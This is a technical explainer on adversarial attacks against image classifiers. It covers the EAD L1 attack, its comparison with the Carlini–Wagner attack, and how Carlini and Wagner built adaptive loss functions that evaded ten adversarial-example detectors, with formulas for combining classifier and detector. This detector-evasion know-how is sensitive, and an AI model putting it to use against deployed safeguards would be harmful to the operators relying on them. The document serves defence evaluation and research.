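On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the L1 distortion by 40% with EAD's solver but by only 1% with tanh and Adam. Changing β had just as little effect when tanh was combined with other optimisers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to gradient methods being inefficient on functions with corners.

The corner can explain why tanh with Adam doesn't produce exact zeros, but it explains the high L1 total less convincingly, since pixel changes close to zero add little to that total. The two columns also differ in penalty strength, because β = 0.01 gives an effective L1 weight of 0.01 with tanh and Adam but at least 1 in EAD's solver.

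On MNIST, β = 0.01 is a weak penalty. An L1 distortion of 22.46 over 784 pixels is an average change of 0.029, where the squared term already has a slope of 0.057. Adding 0.01 to that slope shouldn't alter the solution much. On CIFAR-10, the average change is only 0.0044 and the slope 0.0089, so the same β more than doubles the slope. There, the L1 distortion for tanh with Adam did fall, by 15%.

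A fairer comparison is between tanh at β = 0.01 and EAD's solver at β = 0.0001, because that solver's effective penalty also starts at 0.01. EAD's solver still does better, with reductions of 7% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10, though its penalty rises during the run. So tanh with Adam is probably worse at this task, but most of the published gap comes from unequal penalties.

### Choosing the final image

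A run usually produces many successful images, and EAD has two rules for choosing among them. The elastic-net rule takes the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule takes the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

Suppose one successful image has an L1 distortion of 17 and an L2 distortion of 2.0, and another has 14 and 2.2. With β = 0.001, their elastic-net scores are 4.017 and 4.854, so the elastic-net rule selects the first image, while the L1 rule selects the second. The L1 term contributes less than half a per cent of each score at this β, so the elastic-net rule in effect chooses by L2 distortion. The elastic-net rule uses the stated β, not the much larger penalty that the solver applies.

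### Distortion on three datasets

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 100 ImageNet images with nine targets each. The table gives the mean distortion for random targets with β = 0.001 and κ = 0. All of these attacks succeeded every time.

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
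| MNIST | EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| MNIST | EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, elastic-net rule | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | EAD, elastic-net rule | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet | EAD, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

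With the L1 rule, EAD reduced L1 distortion by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, but increased L2 distortion by 12%, 56% and 127%, respectively. The same β has the largest effect on ImageNet because the L2 attack spreads its change most thinly there, and the penalty removes small changes first.

The comparison also included L1 versions of the single-step and iterated fast gradient methods. The single-step version reached its target on only 39% of MNIST images, 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of ImageNet images. The iterated version needed an L1 distortion of 32.94 on MNIST and 17.53 on CIFAR-10, more than the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which is not designed to minimise L1 distortion. On ImageNet, the iterated version succeeded only 77% of the time.

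Chen and colleagues don't count the changed pixels, but the L1 and L2 norms set a lower limit on the number of changed values. A change to k values has an L1 norm of at most √k times its L2 norm, so k is at least (L1/L2)². For a change with the average ImageNet distortions, the minimum is about 108,000 of the 268,203 values for the L2 attack and only 655 for EAD with the L1 rule, though EAD may have changed many more.

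### Distilled networks

EAD also broke defensive distillation, with success rates at or near 100% at every temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The same experiment shows how temperature affects distortion on CIFAR-10, an effect Carlini and Wagner had measured only on MNIST. The table gives the mean L2 distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack for random targets.

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
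|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.938 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 2.183 | 0.445 |
| 20 | 2.111 | 0.534 |
| 50 | 2.111 | 0.559 |
| 70 | 1.961 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 2.300 | 0.614 |

Distortion shows no steady trend with temperature on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rises by 72% between the lowest and highest temperatures, with most of the increase coming by T = 20. EAD shows a similar pattern, with L1 distortion under the L1 rule rising from 5.6 to 9.8. A higher temperature may have moved adversarial examples further away on CIFAR-10, but nowhere near far enough to make the defence useful. Both attacks use the same loss and the same search over c, so a weakness they share could also explain the rise.

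Chen and colleagues then made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on one distilled at T = 100. The table gives the percentage that produced the chosen label on the distilled network. EAD used the elastic-net rule.

| κ | L2 attack, random target | EAD, random target | L2 attack, hardest target | EAD, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
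| 30 | 78.1 | 76.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| 40 | 87.4 | 95.2 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| 50 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 0.5 | 87.0 |
| 60 | 67.9 | 90.0 | 0 | 13.3 |

EAD's best success rate for random targets was nearly 99%, at κ = 50, while the L2 attack's was below 88%, at κ = 40. Larger distortion doesn't explain the difference, since at κ = 40 EAD's successful examples had lower mean distortion than the L2 attack's in both L1 (52.3 against 61.3) and L2 (4.81 against 4.98).

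The L1 penalty may not explain the difference either, since EAD transferred no better than the L2 attack up to κ = 30, and slightly worse at κ = 20. It transferred better only at high κ, where the L2 attack starts to fail. Chen and colleagues suggest that at high κ the optimiser may not find an image with the required lead. The tanh substitution makes this more likely, because it slows changes to pixels that start out black, and these runs had only 1,000 iterations for each value of c. EAD's solver doesn't have this problem. Running it with β = 0 would have separated the solver's effect from the penalty's, but the transfer results don't include such a run.

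### Adversarial training with L1 examples

To test adversarial training, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 MNIST training images and attacked each one towards all nine wrong labels. This gave 9,000 adversarial examples per attack, which they added to the training set with the correct labels before retraining the network. The table gives the mean distortion each attack then needed for random targets. EAD used the L1 rule.

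| Examples added to training | L2 attack: L1 | L2 attack: L2 | EAD: L1 | EAD: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.46 | 1.972 | 14.11 | 2.211 |
| EAD | 26.11 | 2.468 | 17.04 | 2.653 |
| L2 attack | 24.97 | 2.470 | 15.49 | 2.628 |
| Both | 27.32 | 2.513 | 16.83 | 2.660 |

Both attacks still succeeded every time, but they needed larger changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that L1 examples complement adversarial training. The evidence is thin, because adding both kinds of example raised the L2 distortion by less than 2% over the better single kind and slightly lowered the L1 distortion that EAD needed. The combined set also had twice as many adversarial examples, which could account for the small gains. The adversarial training was also mild, since the examples came from the original network and stayed fixed while the new one trained.

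### The attack on the Madry model

The Madry Lab, a research group at MIT, used adversarial training to produce an MNIST network that resisted L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They made adversarial examples against three undefended networks jointly, then tested whether the examples transferred to the Madry model. The table gives the success rate for random targets, with the mean L1 distortion of the successful examples in parentheses.

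| κ | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% (34.2) | 27.4% (25.8) |
| 30 | 69.4% (68.1) | 85.8% (49.6) |
| 50 | 92.9% (117.5) | 98.5% (93.5) |
| 70 | 34.8% (169.7) | 67.2% (148.9) |

Here EAD clearly leads even at low κ. Sharma and Chen found that increasing β helped a lot at low κ but made little difference at the best κ. With its limit tuned to 0.6, PGD reached 68.5% at an L1 distortion of 188.3.

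The Madry Lab trained the network only against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At κ = 10, EAD's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.876, and at κ = 50 it was 1, the full range from black to white. These examples don't contradict the network's claimed robustness, which doesn't cover changes that large. They show that training against one norm doesn't protect against sparse changes that are large under that norm.

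Sharma and Chen knew they were breaking the competition's rule, but argued that it was unrealistic because L-infinity is a poor measure of visible distortion. Their argument has some merit, since a few strongly altered pixels can be less noticeable than a moderate change to every pixel. But their untargeted visual comparison with PGD uses EAD at κ = 10, where only 39.9% of examples succeeded. At κ = 50, the changes in the targeted examples are hard to call minimal, because their average L1 distortion is 93.5 and the pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to only about 100.

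They also tried to retrain the Madry model with a higher L-infinity limit. Trained at 0.3, it classified 98.16% of ordinary images correctly, but at 0.4 only 11.35%, which is what a network would score by answering "1" every time. At 0.5 and above, failure is unavoidable because the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the digit. So raising the limit is not a practical way to protect a network against sparse changes.

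### EAD and later L1 attacks

Later attacks find smaller L1 changes than EAD. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) adapted APGD, the version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, to the L1 norm, with particular attention to the pixel range. No pixel can change by more than 1, and most have less room than that, so with an L1 budget of 12, the best single step changes more than 24 values on average. Without the pixel limits, it would use the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest gradient.

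Earlier L1 versions of projected gradient descent projected the image onto the L1 budget, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Clipping leaves part of the budget unused, so these attacks never reached some of the permitted images. Croce and Hein's version projects exactly onto both limits together. It starts by changing many values at once and changes fewer as it goes on.

They compared APGD with EAD on 12 CIFAR-10 networks with an L1 budget of 12, giving EAD 9,000 iterations per image and APGD a total of 1,000. Accuracy was lower under APGD on all 12 networks, by 2.6 to 17.9 percentage points. The largest gap was on a network with 26.2% accuracy under EAD and 8.3% under APGD.

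In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues also ranked EAD below newer L1 attacks. The table compares the optimality of Foolbox's EAD, in per cent, with the best L1 result on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | EAD | Best L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82 | 97 |
| Certified defence | 61 | 91 |
| Training for unseen attacks | 48 | 94 |
| Gradient masking | 83 | 93 |
| Training with added data | 86 | 97 |

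PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), which takes proximal gradient steps as EAD does, has the highest mean on CIFAR-10, at 93.2%. EAD ranks fifth among the L1 attacks, with a listed mean of 70%. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where EAD scores 90.7% and APGD scores 98%.

These scores may somewhat understate EAD's performance. Foolbox's version stopped after 442 to 727 of its 2,000 permitted queries on the CIFAR-10 networks. EAD also minimises a mixture of L1 and L2 distortion, while the ranking counts only L1. But extra computation alone is unlikely to close the gap, since EAD had nine times as many iterations as APGD in Croce and Hein's test and still did worse on every network.

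## Ten detectors and the loss functions that evaded them

A detector flags adversarial images so that the system can reject them or ask a person to look. This seemed easier than classifying them correctly, and several research groups turned to it after defensive distillation failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers with their L2 attack. They evaded all ten, in most cases by rewriting the loss function to cover the detector as well as the classifier.

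### Three attackers

The tests involve three attackers, who differ in what they know about the detector:

- With zero knowledge, the attacker is unaware of the detector and runs the ordinary attack on the classifier.
- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the detector's parameters and designs an attack to fool both parts.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy and relies on transfer.

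The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the ordinary attack fails and an attacker with perfect knowledge succeeds. If the ordinary attack succeeds, better-informed attackers can use it too, and an attacker with limited knowledge should fail wherever one with perfect knowledge does.

Detectors also produce false positives by flagging ordinary images as adversarial. Carlini and Wagner counted a detector as broken when it did no better than guessing, even if the defender accepted false positives on half of all ordinary images. In practice, a defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, and an attacker might be satisfied to succeed much less than half the time.

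### The ten proposals

Grosse and colleagues proposed a statistical test and an extra class for adversarial examples. Gong, Wang and Ku trained a second network to recognise them. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached such a network to the classifier's inner layers. Li and Li examined the inner layers with simpler classifiers and separately tried blurring the image. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues measured how typical an image is for the network and how uncertain the network's prediction is. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis (PCA), which separates an image into a set of standard patterns, as did Bhagoji and colleagues.

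The table gives the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack before and after adaptation to each defence. Without a defence, the mean L2 distortion was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on the CIFAR-10 network used to test Metzen and colleagues' detector.

| Proposal | Idea | Result without adaptation | Mean L2 distortion after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra class | Retrain the classifier with a class for adversarial examples | Detects 98.5% (MNIST) | 2.26 (MNIST) |
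| Gong: second network | Train a separate network to recognise them | Detects 98% (MNIST) | 2.31 (MNIST) |
| Metzen: inner layers | Attach a detector network to the classifier's inner layers | Detects 81%, with 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Hendrycks: PCA of pixels | Look for unusual weight on the later patterns | Detects them on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | No increase |
| Bhagoji: fewer dimensions | Classify from the first few patterns only | Not reported | No gain over an ordinary convolutional network |
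| Li: PCA of inner layers | Reject if any of several linear classifiers objects | First classifier detects 62%, with 37% false positives (MNIST) | No adaptation needed |
| Grosse: statistical test | Compare a set of images with a valid set | Misses sets of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | No adaptation needed |
| Feinman: density | Check whether the image resembles training images of its class | Detects them on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 (MNIST) |
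| Feinman: dropout | Check whether randomised networks agree | Detects 75% of high-confidence examples | 3.68 (MNIST); two to five times the baseline (CIFAR-10) |
| Li: blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Two of the ten, blurring and dimension reduction, aren't really detectors, because they change what the classifier sees and flag nothing.

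### Two detectors that missed the ordinary attack

The statistical test by Grosse and colleagues addresses an easier problem than most detectors do. The defender has one set of valid images and must decide whether a second set is all valid or all adversarial. The test measures the distance between the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It then shuffles all the images into two new sets and measures the distance again, repeating this step 1,000 times in Carlini and Wagner's version. If the original sets are further apart than almost all the shuffled pairs, the second set is probably adversarial.

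With sets of 50 MNIST images, the test easily detected fast gradient sign and JSMA examples (p < 0.001). It couldn't distinguish Carlini–Wagner examples from valid images with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This is understandable, since the test compares raw pixel values and the attack hardly changes them. In his dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, Carlini (2018) concludes that statistical tests won't detect adversarial examples without significant modification. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one test that used an approximation of MMD and compared only pixels.

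Li and Li's detector has one linear classifier for each convolutional layer and accepts an image only if all of them do. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, gives its original detection rate as over 85%. The first classifier alone had caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false positives. Even after training on Carlini–Wagner examples, it caught only 62% of them on MNIST and flagged 37% of valid images. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 56% and 40%.

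False positives accumulate in such a chain. If each classifier wrongly rejected 37% of valid images independently of the others, five of them together would reject 90%. The actual chain rejected 92% of valid images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The 8% detection rate that Carlini and Wagner report for adversarial examples on MNIST must be wrong, because the chain rejects anything that any of its classifiers rejects, and the first alone caught 62%. The dissertation omits the 8% figure but keeps the false positive rates, which are high enough to make the detector useless.

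### The blank borders of MNIST

PCA expresses an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. An MNIST image has 784 components. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial examples put more weight on the later components than valid images do. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where adversarial and valid images had similar weights on the first components but very different weights on the last.

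The cause was the black border around the digits. The top two rows of pixels are completely black in 99.9% of the images, as are the two outermost columns on each side, and the bottom row is black in 99%. The last 74 components consist mainly of these pixels. Together, these components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set, all of it rounding error.

The L2 attack, which spreads small changes over many pixels, does change the border. If a pixel is black in every training image and the attack raises it to 0.01, the change is invisible, but one of the last components now has a weight that no valid image gives it. The detector was therefore mostly checking whether the border had changed. When Carlini and Wagner looked at only the first 710 components, the difference between adversarial and valid images became much smaller, and on CIFAR-10 they found none.

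An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. In their slides for *Adversarial Examples are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner describe the attack as changing only regions that ordinary images also use. Their general lesson is to separate the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

Bhagoji and colleagues' proposal would also stop an attacker from using the later principal components, because their classifier ignores them. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that kept all 784. But even the 25-component network was easier to fool and less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network.

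The threefold gain therefore came from comparison with a weak baseline. To separate the effects of PCA and architecture, Carlini and Wagner also reduced each image to its first principal components, converted it back to pixels and gave it to a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images. They consider Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector broken by this result too, because the attack found adversarial examples that changed only the first components.

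### Classifier and detector as one function

The two detectors that learned from adversarial examples did much better against an attacker who didn't know about them. After training on Carlini–Wagner examples from MNIST, Grosse and colleagues' extra class caught 98.5% of new ones, and Gong and colleagues' second network caught 98%. The detectors also caught targeted examples after training on untargeted ones, and high-confidence examples after training on low-confidence ones. On CIFAR-10, though, Carlini found that catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of valid images.

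The extra "adversarial" class doesn't require a new attack, because the logit-margin loss already pushes the target class's logit above those of all other classes, including this one. The attack succeeded every time against the retrained network, and the mean distortion rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

A separate detector D has to become part of the same loss. Let Z_F be the classifier's logits for N classes and Z_D the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a function G with N + 1 classes:

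G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N
G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

The subscript n + 1 stands for the extra class. If Z_D is positive, the extra class has a higher logit than any ordinary class, so G outputs the extra class; if Z_D is negative, G outputs the classifier's usual label. The attack can then run on G as if G were an ordinary network.

Here is an example with three ordinary classes:

| Image | Original, target, third | Z_D | Extra class | Margin loss |
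|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 9, 4, 1 | −2 | −9 | 5 |
| After an attack on the classifier alone | 6, 7, 1 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| After an attack on G | 6.5, 7, 1 | −0.1 | 6.3 | 0 |

In the second row, the image fools the classifier but not the detector. The extra class scores 28 and the target scores 7, so the loss is 28 − 7 = 21, and reducing it means changing the detector's output. In the last row, the target scores higher than the other three classes, and the image evades both networks.

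The confidence parameter κ also applies here. The target's logit must exceed the extra class's by at least κ, so the detector's logit Z_D must be at most −κ divided by the target's logit. With a target logit of 7 and κ = 3.5, Z_D must be −0.5 or lower. A higher κ gives the attacker a larger margin against both networks, which helps when the real detector differs from the attacker's copy.

Carlini and Wagner built G from logits to keep its scale steady, the same reason they had favoured the logit margin in 2016. Their formula works only if the highest classifier logit is positive, a condition they don't mention. Suppose the three logits are −1, −3 and −4, and Z_D is 0.5. The extra class gets 1.5 × −1 = −1.5 and loses to −1, so G treats a flagged image as valid. An attacker can prevent this by adding the same constant to all the classifier's logits, which never changes its label. Adding 10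 gives 9, 7 and 6, and the extra class wins with 13.5.

The attack on G succeeded every time against Gong and colleagues' detector, with a mean distortion of 2.31, an increase of 13%. The increases on CIFAR-10 are less certain. The summary of the 2017 study lists 8% for the extra class and 24% for the second network, but Carlini puts both below 5% in his dissertation.

For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set between attacker and defender. The transfer rate was 98% both between two undefended networks, at a mean distortion of 5.1, and between two networks with the extra class, at 5.3. The defence therefore raised the mean distortion by only 4%, since an attacker who relies on transfer has to make large changes with or without it.

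### A detector on the inner layers

Metzen and colleagues' detector branches off from a middle layer of the classifier and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the detector trains on valid images and adversarial versions of them. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that had cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Random guessing would have been 50% accurate, because half the test images were adversarial. Metzen and colleagues noted that nobody had an effective countermeasure to the Carlini–Wagner attack, but they didn't test their detector against it.

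They did test an attacker who knows about the detector. At each step, this attack moves every pixel by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ)·sign(∇J_cls) + σ·sign(∇J_det)

where J_cls is the classifier's loss, J_det is the detector's loss for the answer "adversarial", and σ sets the balance between them. With σ = 0.3, a pixel moves by 1 unit when both signs agree and by 0.4 units in the classifier's direction when they don't. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. So Metzen and colleagues had already defeated the basic version of their own detector.

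They then hardened a detector by training it against this attack, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ. That result is weaker than it sounds because, for any σ below 0.5, the attack never moves a pixel against the classifier's gradient, even after it has fooled the classifier and only needs to fool the detector. With G, the loss instead depends on whichever rival is still ahead of the target. But Carlini and Wagner report training the detector only on examples made against the classifier, so they don't seem to have tested the hardened version.

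Carlini and Wagner's copy of the basic detector recognised fast gradient sign and JSMA examples 99% of the time. The best version they could train on Carlini–Wagner examples caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 28% of valid images. Changing the optimiser, adding parameters, attaching the detector at a different point in the network or combining several detectors didn't help much.

Some of that weakness may come from training rather than from the method. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, one of Metzen and colleagues' detectors did no better than guessing at recognising small changes, but another, trained on larger changes from the same attack, recognised them with 78% accuracy. Usually, though, detectors trained on large changes do badly on smaller ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Gong and colleagues found the same problem. A defender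 who trains only on crude attacks is therefore poorly prepared for an attack that searches for the smallest change that works.

An attack on G fooled both the classifier and the detector. The mean distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but was still invisible. When the attacker knew the classifier but had to train a separate copy of the detector, 84% of low-confidence examples still evaded detection. A higher κ raised this to 98% and increased the distortion by another 28%.

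### Blurring as the first layer

Li and Li's blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. If neighbouring pixels change by +0.1 and −0.1 in a chequerboard pattern, five changes in a block have one sign and four have the other, so the average changes by only 0.011. If all nine pixels rise by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1.

Blurring corrected 80% of the low-confidence examples from the ordinary attack. An attacker unaware of the blur could still succeed with a higher κ, but needed about three times the distortion.

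For an attacker who knows about it, the blur is simply one more convolutional layer with nine equal weights. Carlini and Wagner therefore attacked the combined network

F′(x) = F(blur(x))

and computed gradients through the filter. The attack could then favour changes that survive averaging, and the mean distortion didn't increase at all. Li and Li had themselves called the method "overly simplistic".

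### Adding a term for density

Feinman and colleagues started from the idea that natural images occupy a small region of all possible images and that an adversarial change pushes an image out of it. Their density score compares the image with training images of the class that the network assigns. It uses φ(x), the output of the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to have a simpler shape than it has in pixels:

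KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images s in Xₜ, the set with label t. KDE stands for kernel density estimation, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Carlini and Wagner's version of the formula omits the minus sign, but without it distant images would count most. The detector flags an image whose score is below a threshold.

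To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss term:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·(ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))
ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0)

where ℓ is the usual logit-margin loss and ε is the median of −log KDE over the training images. Once ℓ₂ reaches zero, the image looks more typical of its class than half of the training images do.

Suppose σ is 2 and the class has three training images. A typical image at distances of 2, 2 and 4 from them has a density of 0.25 and a −log KDE of 1.4. An adversarial example at distances of 6, 6 and 8 has a density of 0.00008 and a −log KDE of 9.4. If ε is 1.4, ℓ₂ is 8 for the adversarial example. Far from the training images, the density is almost flat, but −log KDE grows roughly with the squared distance, so taking the logarithm keeps the gradient usable.

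The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then continues from it with both loss terms and a new value of c. To save time, it computes the density from 100 randomly chosen training images. The attack succeeded on MNIST, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people may start to notice the changes. An attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data did equally well.

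The attack needed no adaptation on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the ordinary adversarial examples had a *higher* density than the original images. Carlini and Wagner leave open why the datasets differ. Feinman and colleagues had expected density to fail when an example is very close to the wrong class's training images, and they added a measure of uncertainty for such cases.

### Randomised networks

The uncertainty measure relies on dropout, which normally switches off random neurons only during training. Feinman and colleagues kept it on and ran each test image through the network 50 times. They expected the runs to agree on a natural image and to disagree on an adversarial one. With L runs and F_r for the network's probabilities in one run, the uncertainty is

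U(x) = (1/L)·Σ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L)·ΣF_r(x)‖²

U is the variance of the probabilities across runs, added up over the classes. It is zero when all runs give the same probabilities. If there are two classes, and 29 of 30 runs give the first class probability 1 while the other run gives the second class probability 1, U is 0.064. This one disagreement is enough for the detector to flag the image, because Carlini and Wagner's threshold is 0.02.

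At that threshold, the detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples on MNIST and flagged fewer than 1% of valid images. It also caught 75% of high-confidence examples from the unadapted Carlini–Wagner attack.

Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it with another version of G, in which the extra class gets

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where τ is the threshold. This expresses the detector's rule correctly, since the extra class wins exactly when U exceeds τ (again, if the top logit is positive). But the attack rarely produced a successful adversarial example. The trouble was that U depends on probabilities instead of logits.

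Suppose half of the 30 runs favour the target by 14 logits and the other half favour the original class by 14. U is then 0.5, far above the threshold. Changing the image so that each opposing run favours the original class by only 13 logits shifts the probabilities in those runs by about 0.0000014, so U hardly changes. The gradient grows many thousands of times larger as the opposing runs approach a tie, so no single c works, as with the probability-based losses in 2016.

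The attack that worked leaves U out altogether. It fixes K random selections of neurons, which gives K ordinary networks with logits Zⱼ, and adds up their margin losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ, −κ )

In the example, with κ = 0, each of the 15 opposing runs contributes 14, for a total of 210. Moving each of them by one logit reduces the total to 195, so the gradient is useful from the start. Runs that already favour the target contribute nothing. If K is large enough and every sampled network gives the target label, a newly drawn one will probably do so too, and U will be small. (Carlini and Wagner call this loss an average, but an average differs from a sum only by a factor of K, which the search over c can absorb.)

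This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, it needed a mean distortion of 3.68, 80% more than without a defence. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest increase of any defence, though evading the density detector took slightly more distortion, at 3.81. For CIFAR-10, one version of the study lists a 95% increase and another lists a distortion about five times as large, though in both the changes often remain invisible.

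An attacker facing random networks has much the same problem as one relying on transfer, because the example must fool networks the attacker hasn't seen. Unsurprisingly, then, 90% of the finished examples also fooled a second dropout network trained on different data. Raising this rate to 98% increased the distortion by another 15%, to 4.23.

### How much the failures prove

None of the ten detectors withstood an informed attacker, and several of the original evaluations had relied on attacks that were too weak. This is good evidence against these ten defences, but it doesn't prove that detection is impossible, because all ten came from about a year of early work and each attack exploited the design of one detector.

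Even the tests of these proposals left a few gaps. Feinman and colleagues fed density and uncertainty into a single detector, but Carlini and Wagner evaded the two measures separately. An example that passes one test may fail the other. Adding both terms to the same loss would probably work, but Carlini and Wagner don't report trying it. Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector is a similar case.

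A more general reason to doubt that adding a network will help is that a classifier and a detector together act as one classifier with an extra class, and neural classifiers had all proved easy to fool. Metzen and colleagues point out in reply that only some of the images that fool the classifier also fool the detector, so the attacker has fewer to choose from. The results are consistent with both arguments, since each added network made the attack harder, but only by 10% to 34% in the main tests.

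The density and dropout detectors increased the distortion an attack needed by much more, at least on MNIST. These increases may overstate the protection, since a better adaptive attack might need less distortion. On CIFAR-10, the original distortion was so small that even a large relative increase often left it invisible.

### Advice for testing a defence

Carlini and Wagner end the study with advice for people who propose defences. Much of it concerns the choice of attack:

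- Use a strong iterative attack, such as theirs. Fast gradient sign and JSMA are acceptable as first tests but not as the only ones.
- Attack the complete defence with full knowledge of it. This means building a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, then minimising it with a strong attack.
- If that attack succeeds, test whether high-confidence examples made on a separately trained copy transfer to the real defence.
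- Test on CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST, since several defences that helped on MNIST did nothing on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of the success rate at one chosen distance. Papers that choose different distances are hard to compare.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a detector. Suppose half of the test images are adversarial. A detector that catches 20% of them with no false positives is 60% accurate. A detector that catches 90% but also flags 70% of valid images has the same accuracy. The first could be useful as one check among several, while the second would make most systems unusable. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report both the true positive and false positive rates, or at least the share of adversarial examples caught when 1% of valid images are flagged.

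The false positive rate matters even more when attacks are rare. In the 2017 test, Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 81% of attacks and flagged 28% of valid images. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, a detector with those rates would catch 810 attacks in a million images and raise about 280,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real.

The last recommendation is to release source code. Carlini and Wagner couldn't obtain the code for the extra-class defence, so they had to write their own version to attack it. They published the code for their attacks on a web page titled *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

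## Later defences and the margin loss in present-day evaluation

Two defences from 2017, MagNet and feature squeezing, filter an image and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. Feature squeezing detected nearly all Carlini–Wagner examples made without knowledge of the defence, but missed many from much cruder attacks. Researchers have since used the logit margin in fixed-budget attacks, which now dominate robustness testing.

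### Filters that change the image

MagNet, by Meng and Chen, passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It compares the classifier's predictions for the original and the rebuilt image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, make the same comparison with fixed filters that need no training:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to a few levels. With i bits, a pixel x becomes round(x·(2ⁱ − 1))/(2ⁱ − 1), so one bit leaves only black and white.
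- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated odd pixels.
- Non-local means averages each patch of the image with similar patches elsewhere in it.

For a filter s, the detector's score is the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities:

score(x) = ‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁

The score is 0 if the filter changes nothing. It reaches 2 if the network is certain of one class before filtering and of another afterwards. With several filters, the detector takes the highest score and flags the image if it exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary images, so that the detector would flag no more than 5% of them.

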